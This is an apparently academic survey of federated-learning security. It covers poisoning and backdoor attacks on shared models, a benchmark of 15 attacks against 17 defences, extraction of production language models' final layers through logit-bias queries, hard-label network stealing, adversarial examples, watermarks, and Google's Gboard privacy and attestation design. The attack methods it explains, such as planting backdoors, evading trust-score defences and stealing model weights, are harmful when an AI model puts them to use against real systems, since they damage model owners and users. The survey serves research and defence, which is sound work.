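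Trust-based defences can also miss damage they don't measure. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds noise to lower accuracy and also flips attributes such as gender in the attacker's data, to make the model treat groups differently. The paper reports that existing defences failed against this attack, even when accuracy and fairness methods were combined. Its own defence scores every client on both accuracy and fairness, but again needs clean data on the server, which it supplements with synthetic examples.

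### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks of their choice, which makes results hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a common benchmark, FLPoison, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They used both FedSGD and an algorithm related to FedAvg that takes several local steps, each with evenly and unevenly distributed data, for a total of 2,040 settings.

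The table shows averages for MNIST. Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1%. The last column comes from Mouri and colleagues' separate tests of XFED on MNIST, which used a different network and 20% dishonest clients.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks and backdoors | Accuracy points lost to XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 62.4% | 76.7% | 81.4 |
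| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% | 15.2 |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 32.5% | 12.5 |
| Clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% | Not tested |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 33.6% | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% | 7.4 |

FLTrust did best in all three columns. The benchmark paper attributes this partly to the server's model, which trained on data with the same distribution as the clients' data. Clipping helped against untargeted attacks but did almost nothing against backdoors, and the reverse was true of MultiKrum.

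FLAME and SignGuard held up reasonably well in the FLPoison benchmark but collapsed under the XFED attack, while the older median and trimmed mean lost only 12 to 15 points. Mouri and colleagues explain that filters such as FLAME and SignGuard discard whole updates that look abnormal and average the rest. XFED's updates look normal, so they enter the average in full. The median and trimmed mean work on each weight separately, so they still limit some of the damage.

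Bucketing reached 38.5% accuracy under untargeted attacks, far below the plain average. Each attacker may have corrupted its whole group, and the settings may also have been unsuitable.

Among untargeted attacks, the simple ones worked surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across defences fell from 71.2% to 50.3% with random noise, 54.2% with reversed signs and 50.5% with the Fang attack. A Little Is Enough only reduced it to 70.1%, because its formula gave a $z$ too small for that dataset.

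Uneven data made the subtle attacks much stronger. Under FedSGD on MNIST, Min-Max reduced average accuracy to 87.2% when clients' data were alike and to 27.6% when they differed. Honest clients' updates lie further apart when their data differ, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. With uneven data, FLTrust kept average accuracy at about 80% across the untargeted tests, compared with about 66% for the next best defences.

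*BadNets*, in which dishonest clients add a trigger to some of their training images and change the labels, was the simplest backdoor and the most successful, working on 73% to 74% of triggered inputs on average. Edge-case attacks worked on 60% for MNIST and 41% for CIFAR-10, and Neurotoxin on 52% and 26%. The benchmark paper ranks edge-case attacks among the strongest, but says that attacks like Neurotoxin are hampered by several settings that need adjusting to each dataset and training scheme. Neurotoxin was designed to make backdoors last longer after the attackers leave, which these scores don't measure.

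This seems to contradict Bagdasaryan's finding that false data alone achieve little. Scale probably explains the difference. In FLPoison, every client takes part in every round, so the attackers are always present, whereas in Bagdasaryan's experiment a few attackers competed with 80,000 participants.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Most of these experiments give the attacker a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for phones. Google trains its phone keyboard with federated learning, and the keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of clients would control about 250 million phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

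They tested much smaller shares: 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These are the accuracies they report for a server that uses the plain average:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

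Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. Their data-poisoning results support this, but one dishonest client in 10,000 still reduced accuracy by ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust rules, attackers who controlled 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Clipping protected the model as well as far more complex rules did, and limiting how much data each client could contribute was enough to stop data poisoning.

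The study covers only untargeted attacks. Planting a backdoor takes far fewer dishonest clients. If 0.01% of phones are dishonest and each round uses 1,000 phones, about one round in ten will include an attacker. That is roughly 950 rounds out of 10,000, and model replacement needs only one if the server doesn't limit the size of updates. In Fenaux's experiments, a single client out of 20 could plant a backdoor even with a limit. The benchmark's result for clipping also suggests that limiting the size of updates may not prevent backdoors.

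Small consortia raise a different problem, since one hospital out of five is 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting. They consider model poisoning unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. The latter view is a judgement about organisations, not an experimental result, and these safeguards offer little protection if someone does break into one of the participants.

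An attacker might also create fake clients instead of hijacking real ones. By emulating phones, it could add 250,000 fake clients to a million real ones and control 20% of all clients. In MPAF, an attack from 2022, each fake client pulls the shared model $w_t$ towards a deliberately bad model $w'$ by sending $\lambda(w' - w_t)$. PoisonedFL, from 2025, keeps pushing in the same direction over many rounds so that the effects don't cancel out. Both attacks need only the models that the server sends to every client.

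In Mouri's tests on MNIST, fake clients making up 20% of participants lowered accuracy by about 84 points when the server used plain averaging. With a defence in place, the MPAF attack lowered accuracy by less than 6 points and PoisonedFL by at most 14. Fake-client attacks also fail if the server can verify that its clients are real devices, so client verification matters as much here as the averaging rule.

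Mouri and colleagues dispute Shejwalkar's conclusion. They argue that malware could spread through malicious apps or tampered software updates and then poison each phone's training without a central server that defenders could find. In a simulation with 10,000 clients, of whom 1% took part in each round, SignGuard lost about 22 points with a 5% share of attackers and 73 with a 20% share.

This doesn't refute the argument about phones, because their smallest share of dishonest clients, 1%, is ten to 100 times the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and they didn't test clipping alone, the low-overhead defence that the earlier study recommends. The results do show that some defences fail when the share is well below the 20% that earlier attacks usually needed. Most of Mouri's experiments simulate institutions, for example with eight dishonest clients out of 40. Yet they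 also write that breaching several such organisations would be extremely difficult.

### Problems with the tests

A defence can look strong because the attack was weak. Withstanding A Little Is Enough on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for a defence, since that attack lowered accuracy by only about one point on average across all the defences. An attacker who knew the defence could tune $z$ against it. XFED is deliberately not adapted to the defence it faces, so FLTrust's good result against XFED doesn't show how FLTrust would perform against an attack designed for it. An attacker targeting FLTrust might keep its update within 60 degrees of the reference, which guarantees a trust score of at least 0.5, and choose a harmful update within that limit.

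Fixed settings can also make a defence look worse than it is. FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other, didn't run properly on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark because its settings didn't suit the dataset. In Mouri's tests, it did badly against a few attackers, better against more of them, and badly again when they made up a high share of clients. Averaging these results would hide this pattern, which an attacker could exploit.

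The choice of trusted data favours some defences. Mouri and colleagues drew FLTrust's root dataset at random from the training data and balanced its classes. A real server would have to collect such data without seeing what the clients hold, and the clients' data may be private because nobody can collect a representative sample.

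## Experiments on copying the model and on inputs that fool it

In ordinary federated learning, the model's weights are secret only from outsiders, because every client holds them during training. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that each client also receives a fresh copy when training ends.

A group of hospitals that plans to publish its model has no reason to mind if someone copies it. A company that trains a keyboard model on its customers' phones might mind, because a competitor can install the app and read the weights from a phone it controls. Banks that train a fraud detector together may resent a member that contributes nothing useful and gets the same model as everyone else. *FedThief* (2025) studies a more aggressive member, which degrades the shared model and keeps a better one for itself.

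### Copying a model through its answers

Outsiders who can only send queries have to work harder to copy the model, but not much harder if it is very simple. For example, a logistic regression with two inputs reports a probability $p$, and converting $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. If the converted answers are 1 for the input (0, 0), 3 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), then $b$ is 1, $w_1$ is 2 and $w_2$ is −1. Three queries reveal the whole model, and a logistic regression with 1,000 inputs takes 1,001.

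To copy a large network, attackers usually train their own model on its answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes Model Leeching, an attack that trained a much smaller model on ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's replies to task-specific questions. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), early methods needed millions of queries, while newer ones choose prompts that reveal more.

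An imitation only has to do well on the tasks the thief cares about. Other attacks aim to recover the actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for one layer of several commercial models.

### How a table of scores reveals a model's width

A language model summarises its input as a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state, where $h$ is the model's *width*. A final matrix $W$ turns this list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The attack exploits the fact that the vocabulary is much larger than the width.

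Suppose the width is 2 and the vocabulary has four words, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Three prompts give these results:

| Hidden state (secret) | Scores the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus the second. The row from any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two, so the attacker can infer from the number of independent rows, called the *rank*, that the width is 2. In general, if the columns of $H$ are the hidden states and the columns of $Q$ are the corresponding scores, then $Q = WH$, and the rank of $Q$ can't exceed the width $h$. The rank equals $h$ if the prompts are varied enough and $W$ has no redundant columns.

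Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every row look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the singular values suddenly drop. The estimated width was within one of the true width for five of six public models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

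The same calculation recovers $W$, apart from an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, because rotating the hidden states and applying the opposite rotation in $W$ leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

Commercial services showed log-probabilities for only about five top tokens, but they also let users add a *bias* to the score of any token. Suppose the top token has a score of 5 and a rare token has 2. Adding 10 to the rare token raises its score to 12, which puts it in the visible list, 7 above the top token. The attacker subtracts the 10 and learns that the true difference is −3. Each query reveals this difference for four tokens, and repeated queries cover the whole vocabulary.

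Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

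OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the prices no longer apply.

### What later attacks recover

The attack has not been extended to deeper layers. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that many different networks could lie beneath the same final layer. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one hidden matrix could change without affecting any output. An attacker therefore can't identify those exact weights, but this doesn't protect the model much, since any weights that give the same outputs would serve the attacker as well. Carlini and colleagues point to a more practical obstacle, the non-linearity of the deeper layers.

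Attackers can now get much further in copying small networks. A ReLU neuron puts a bend in the model's output at the point where it switches on. For example, a network that computes 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) returns 0, 0, 0, 6 and 12 for inputs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The bend at 2 shows where the neuron switches on, and the slope after it is 6. The attacker can't tell whether the two weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but both versions give identical answers.

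Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". To copy such a model, an attacker traces the boundary between two labels and looks for bends in it. The bends caused by each neuron reveal its weights except for their overall sign, which determines the side of the bend on which the neuron is active. Earlier work needed 100 to 1,000 points per neuron to find the sign. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, find it with about 50 points, which the attacker has usually already collected. They got 506 of 510 signs right on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

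They also ran the complete attack on networks trained to recognise digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time, but the test inputs were random numbers, so agreement on real pictures could differ. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, and that the model computes with high precision.

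*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the first of these assumptions for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. A neuron with a 3-by-3 filter responds to only nine positions in each input channel, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. That pattern reveals the filter size, and similar patterns reveal the rest of the layer's design. The method identified the architecture of every model tested.

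Deep networks remain difficult to copy. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker rarely sees it switch. It also shows that catching a switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. The paper proposes recovering such neurons from their effects on later layers, an approach Ito and colleagues also use.

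Given these results, attackers still cannot make an exact copy of a large language model, but they may be able to make one of a small federated model behind a public prediction service.

### Inputs that exploit the gradient

Someone who has the weights can also work out which small changes to an input would mislead the model. Training computes how the error $\ell$ responds to each weight. The attacker instead computes how it responds to each input number, and moves every number a small distance in the direction that increases the error:

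$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change (not the privacy measure).

Suppose a model multiplies four pixels by the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A grey sign with all pixels at 0.5 scores 1. The attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights by $\epsilon$ = 0.15 and raises the others by the same amount, which gives (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65). The score falls to −0.2, so the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

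Pictures with more pixels need much smaller changes. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers. If each had a weight of 1 or −1, changing every number by 0.01 in the worst direction would move the score by about 31. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.6.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a 2017 attack for outsiders, who don't have the model's gradient. The attacker trains a substitute on the target's outputs and designs inputs that fool the substitute. Many of these inputs also fool the target, but the attacker can't be sure that the two models are similar enough. A client in ordinary federated learning has the same weights as its victims, so it can test an input privately until it works. The server has nothing unusual to detect, because the attack doesn't require a dishonest update.

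Li and colleagues describe another attack for cases where the parties hold different columns of data about the same people. In this attack, one party controls the model's answer with only its own part of the input. For example, a retailer might find purchase records that make a joint credit model approve a loan whatever income the bank enters.

### Attacks by clients, and training against them

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attacks by clients and outsiders in a simulation with 40 clients. Each attack took ten gradient steps within a fixed limit on the total change. They also tested *adversarial training*, in which clients create adversarial examples from their own data and train on them with the correct labels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

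| Training method | Normal images | Attacked by a client | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Without a defence, an attacker gained little from having the weights on these images, because the outsider's attack already worked almost every time. The outsider was unusually well equipped in this test because its substitute model was also trained by FedAvg. On photographs of faces, the undefended model kept 13% accuracy against the outsider and 0% against a client.

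Adversarial training protected the model much better against outsiders than against clients. It stopped most of the outsider's attacks, but the model still misclassified 70% of the images that a client had altered. On a set of news articles, it raised accuracy against outsiders from 25% to 61% but did not help against clients. The difference might have been smaller if the outsider had also used adversarial training on its substitute model.

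Kim and colleagues' own defence, in the last row, gives each client a somewhat different model, so an attacker no longer has its victim's exact weights. Accuracy under attack by a client rose from 30% to 48%, but accuracy on normal images fell by another 14 points.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, repeated this kind of test with newer attacks. The attacker used its own locally trained model to fool other clients. Xiong and colleagues compared adversarial training with a version that adds a filter to each client's input. The filter splits an image into patterns of different strength and learns to weaken those that attacks exploit. The table shows results for one network, VGG11, under whichever of four attacks did the most damage:

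| Images and clients' data | No defence: normal / attacked | Adversarial training: normal / attacked | With the filter: normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 94.5% / under 1% | 93.5% / 78.0% | 92.6% / 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, different | 87.0% / under 1% | 86.1% / 45.1% | 83.6% / 49.9% |
| House numbers, similar | 97.8% / under 1% | 95.7% / 42.9% | 95.7% / 45.6% |
| House numbers, different | 95.3% / under 1% | 93.6% / 27.4% | 94.1% / 28.5% |

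On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did much better in Xiong's test than the 30% in Kim's. Kim and colleagues seem to have allowed larger changes to each image, and in Xiong's test the attacker's model differed from the victim's after local training. Xiong's figures therefore don't show what would happen if the victim used the shared model exactly as the server sent it.

Xiong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how differently an adversarial example can affect two clients' models, and this limit grows with the difference between their data. They conclude that attacks transfer less well between dissimilar clients. Their measurements show this tendency, but the effect gave undefended models no useful protection. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was much lower when the clients' data differed.

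Defences against adversarial examples have also often failed against attackers who study them. Kim and colleagues tried an attack suited to personalised models, in which several clients with different data averaged their changes to an image. It fooled more of the personalised models that had no adversarial training, but the combined defence withstood it. Xiong and colleagues tested their filter only against existing attacks.

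### Query limits

A service can make extraction harder by revealing less. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias option with a list of forbidden words, which would stop their attack but remove a feature that some customers need. Forbidding users to combine biases with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive, raising the cost for the smallest model from $4 to about $40.

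Adding noise to the scores also makes them less useful to customers. In Khilar's toy model, noise made the recovered matrix less accurate but never hid the width. Carlini and colleagues disguised the width by adding fake dimensions filled with noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

Many services already hide most of a model's output probabilities, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the usual maximum returned. But *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) reports that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without closely matching its probabilities, so hiding probabilities protects the model's weights better than its abilities.

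A query limit has to apply to each person, but an attacker can open many accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes looking for patterns across many requests, since each one may look harmless by itself. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors.

### Encrypted computation

*Homomorphic encryption* allows calculations on encrypted data, so a federated learning server can combine clients' updates without decrypting them. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a doctoral thesis by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel that tested this on about 21,800 heart recordings divided among simulated hospitals. Encryption increased computation by about 30% when hospitals held the same measurements on different patients, 450% when they held different measurements on the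 same patients, and 1,200% in the most complicated arrangement. Accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99.9%.

This protects updates, and potentially the model, from the company that runs the server. The hospitals can still see the model because they decrypt it to train. If all the hospitals share one key, any one of them can expose everyone's updates by passing the key to the server.

Hiding the weights from clients as well would require each client to train an encrypted model without holding the key. Every layer would have to run under encryption, including the comparisons in each ReLU, which are particularly slow. Trusted hardware is the usual alternative. Neither approach prevents extraction through queries, because an attacker who gets correct answers can still train an imitation on them.

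### Giving clients part of the network

In a *split network*, the client runs the first few layers and sends the results to the server, which runs the rest. The client never receives the later layers, so it can't simply save the whole model. But the two sides have to exchange messages for every batch instead of once per round.

The client also gives up some privacy. Suppose its layer computes $2a + b$ and $a - b$ from two private numbers and sends the results, 7 and 2, to the server. A server that has the layer's weights can solve the equations and recover $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. A ReLU or a narrower layer destroys some of this information, but it may also remove details that the model needs.

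A client that sees the model's outputs can try to extract the missing layers, and knowing their exact inputs gives it an advantage. If the server keeps only a final linear layer, the client can solve for it as in the logistic regression example. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on language models that recovered a private final layer on top of a public network in this way.

Splitting the model doesn't reliably prevent adversarial examples either. During training, the server has to send back the gradient for the numbers it received. The client can carry that gradient back through its own layers to the input, which gives it everything the gradient-sign formula requires.

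### Watermarks

A *watermark* helps an owner prove that someone copied a model. The owner trains the model to give chosen wrong answers to a secret set of inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. Suppose the owner uses 20 secret images, each with a label chosen at random from ten classes. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each label, its chance of matching at least 15 is about one in 100 billion.

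The owner can use this evidence only after a theft, and only if the thief's model is accessible. The mark is a backdoor, so methods for removing backdoors could also remove it. A thief can retrain the copy on clean data, or train an imitation using ordinary queries that never include the secret images. The thief could also add a second watermark and claim to be the owner, so it is important to register the original with a trusted third party beforehand.

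In federated training, if every client receives the same watermarked model, the watermark shows that the model was leaked but not which client leaked it. To identify the leaker, the server would have to send each client a slightly different model. Clients that compare models to catch a malicious server would then flag the differences, and they couldn't easily tell a harmless watermark from an attempt to extract their data.

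## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far ran on simulated clients. Companies and institutions that use federated learning publish much less about their systems, but Google has described its Android keyboard, Gboard, in unusual detail.

### Who uses it

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, write that Google has used federated learning on Android to predict words and suggest emoji, text selections and replies. Apple has used it for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's personalised speech recognition. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, report that Apple encrypts updates with keys that last one round, combines them in memory and applies differential privacy. Apple had not published its device or server code, so outsiders couldn't check that it did this.

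Groups of hospitals have used federated learning to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors. OpenFL, Intel's federated learning software, can also run the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on each client's own machine. Daly and colleagues explain that this protects the model from the client and lets the server check which code produced an update. The TEE therefore addresses both model copying and model poisoning, though a client could still supply false data.

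Public accounts of financial systems can give little detail about security. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) says that a federated model at Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings detected fraud with an 80% success rate and kept NT$360 million from criminals. The commentary argues for wider use of federated learning and doesn't describe how Fubon protects the updates.

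### The privacy guarantees of Google's keyboard

In 2023, Google published privacy parameters for more than twenty Gboard language models. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predict the next word and models that re-rank candidate words as someone types. Each training round used at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7.

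These are five of the models, with $\rho$ (the privacy loss that adds up over rounds) and $\varepsilon$ for a $\delta$ of one in 10 billion:

| Model | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could join | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, US English, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.49 |
| Re-ranking, Russian | 870 | 3 | 0.32 | 5.13 |
| Re-ranking, French | 1,300 | 4 | 0.61 | 7.31 |
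| Re-ranking, British English | 1,220 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.01 |
| Next word, Portuguese in Portugal | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 |

The Portuguese model has the weakest guarantee despite having the fewest rounds. Only about 830,000 phones were available to train it, so at 6,500 per round the server would run out of new phones after about 128 rounds. A timer on each phone sets a minimum wait before it can take part again, but the small population limits how long that wait can be.

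The values of $\rho$ are higher than the earlier formula for independent noise would give. For two rounds with a noise multiplier of 7, that formula gives only 0.02, compared with the published 0.25. The difference comes from the training method, DP-FTRL, which adds noise to running totals instead of to each round separately. In its standard form, it assigns one noise value to each of a set of nested blocks of rounds. The total after seven rounds combines three blocks (rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7), so it contains three noise values instead of seven. Over 1,360 rounds, the total never contains more than ten. The model therefore gets much less noise, but each phone's update counts in about 11 overlapping blocks, which increases its privacy loss.

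Google chose this method because its guarantee doesn't require the server to pick phones at random, which is hard when phones are available only some of the time.

The protection varies a lot across the table. For an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, an $\varepsilon$ of 4.49 limits the true-positive rate of membership inference to about 0.9%. The Portuguese model has an $\varepsilon$ of 13.69, at which the same formula gives no limit, so its guarantee doesn't rule out a very successful attack.

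The figures also depend on several conditions:

- They cover everything one phone contributes, however much its owner types. A person with two phones gets weaker protection.
- They cover every intermediate model as well as the finished one, so the other phones in training can't learn more than the guarantee allows.
- They cover one training run, and leave out the privacy cost of tuning the settings and choosing the final version.
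- They assume that the server adds the noise correctly.

A phone can also contribute to more than one model. The British English next-word model has a $\rho$ of 0.48, so a phone that joined the maximum number of rounds for both British models would have a total $\rho$ of 1.37. By the earlier formula, that converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 12.6.

The noise seems to have done little harm to the product. In live tests on US English, people picked suggested words 0.39% less often than with the previous model, which had no differential privacy. Xu and colleagues announced that all of Gboard's neural next-word models now had formal privacy guarantees and that future language models would need them too.

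### Reading typed words from an update

A server that adds noise after receiving an update can still read the update first. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) tested how much Gboard's server could learn this way. They extracted the next-word model from the app, trained it on a public collection of American text messages, and tried to recover the messages from the change in its weights.

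The first part of their attack uses the same leak that reveals an image's label, with the 9,502 words in the model's dictionary in place of image classes. The server only has to compare the final layer before and after training. For the sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six entries stood out, one for each word. (The published algorithm subtracts the old weights from the new and looks for negative values. By the paper's own derivation, those differences should be positive for typed words, so the subtraction needs to go the other way.)

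To put the recovered words in order, the attacker uses the updated model to generate one sentence starting with each word, allowing only recovered words. The attacker then keeps the sentences to which the updated model assigns a much higher probability than the old model did.

Suliman and Leith tested this word-recovery attack on sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences. It stayed accurate regardless of the number of sentences, training passes or examples per batch. Adding noise at each local training step created false matches, but these had smaller values than the true ones, so a simple threshold removed most of them. Adding larger amounts of noise to the final weights stopped the attack but left the model no longer useful.

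Recovering whole sentences was harder. It worked best after 50 to 1,000 passes over the same text, because by then the model had nearly memorised it. The Gboard training procedure that Xu and colleagues published makes only one pass per round, so Suliman and Leith's strongest sentence results don't describe normal Gboard training. They did sometimes recover good sentences from a single step by artificially enlarging the update.

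The dictionary also gives some protection. The model replaces unknown words with a placeholder, so the attack can't recover an unusual surname or a phone number that isn't in the dictionary. Common words can still be sensitive, and Suliman and Leith point out that a list of words alone could be enough for keyword surveillance.

The result shows what an honest-but-curious server could learn if it received an individual update from this model. The researchers generated all the updates themselves, so they did not show that anyone had read a real user's messages.

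### What Google changed

A footnote in Google's 2016 paper on word-count models shows that the company knew about this kind of leak from the start. By 2022, Google had also trained a Spanish next-word model with formal differential privacy. But the server added the noise needed for that guarantee, so it didn't address Suliman and Leith's attack.

Secure aggregation addresses the attack because the server then sees only the sum of the clients' updates. Suliman and Leith wrote in October 2022 that Gboard did not yet use it. In May 2023, Xu and colleagues reported using it for two models, US English and Spanish, and said that it made training notably slower, but they didn't mention the attack. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the changes as part of a multi-year effort, so the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted them.

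Suliman and Leith also argue that secure aggregation adds little protection if Google runs both the server and the registry of client identities, because a dishonest operator could then invent all the clients except one. Client-side noise would limit what this reveals about the remaining client, but these two models didn't use it.

### Moving the training off the phone

In Google's newest system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of computing updates. Trusted execution environments on Google's servers then decrypt the data and train the model. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning, under a definition that Google researchers proposed in 2024. That definition requires clients to keep control over who can use their data and how, but unlike the original definition, it doesn't require the data to stay on their devices.

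The change prevents several of the attacks described in earlier sections. The server can't send phones a rigged model to train, and its operator doesn't receive individual gradients. An attacker who controls a phone can no longer write its update and has to rely on false data, which is a much weaker attack in large populations. But if the protected hardware fails, it may expose people's text instead of updates computed from it.

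An earlier version of the approach helped Gboard find new words, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. Both uses depend on *attestation*, which lets a phone check what software a remote TEE is running before it sends anything. The steps are:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the firmware that starts the TEE. It signs this with a key derived from a secret in the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates show that the chip is genuine.
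2. The firmware computes a hash of the next layer of software, and each layer does the same for the one after it. The last layer is a *key service*, which creates an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key inside the TEE.
3. The phone checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of software that Google has approved. It also checks that the approval appears in a public log, whose entries nobody can quietly change or delete.
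4. The phone checks that the log also contains the *access policy*, which lists the programs allowed to process the data.
5. The phone encrypts its data, binds them to that policy and uploads them.
6. The key service releases the decryption key only to another TEE that passes a similar check and runs a program on the list.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar client check in a system for collecting statistics. There, the client also checks the settings the TEE started with, because approved software could still be unsafe with the wrong settings.

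### What this lets people verify

The approved program in Google's system is public, so an outside expert can read how it clips contributions and adds noise. They can also build the software from its source code and check that the hash matches. In one example policy, the program stops if its privacy loss would exceed a $\rho$ of 0.58. With the older system, phone owners could inspect the software on their own devices with considerable effort, but they could not check what the server did.

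The system must also stop an operator from running an approved program too often. If the operator could repeat a training round 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would reduce the noise by a factor of ten. The key service therefore records which results each program has released. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes during round 206, it may restart from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because that would release another version of the model from round 200.

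Google can still keep the code that prepares each person's data secret, as long as that code handles one person at a time and the public program then applies clipping and noise. These protections limit each person's influence regardless of what the secret code does to their data.

The first check still happens on the phone, in software that Google also supplies. Eichner and colleagues publish the relevant client code, but say apps may include proprietary parts or be impossible for outsiders to rebuild exactly. The public log makes a harmful program visible but doesn't block it, so someone still has to notice the problem. Eichner and colleagues suggest requiring an independent auditor's signature as well as Google's, but say their production system did not do this.

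### Better privacy without slower typing

Collecting the data first lets the server plan when to use each upload. On the old system, a Japanese model trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. About 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones that are often available no longer have more influence than others.

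Spacing out the uploads also reduces the noise needed. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone could have taken part in eight rounds on the old system but only three on the new one. To reach a $\rho$ of 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, whereas the new one needed 5.16.

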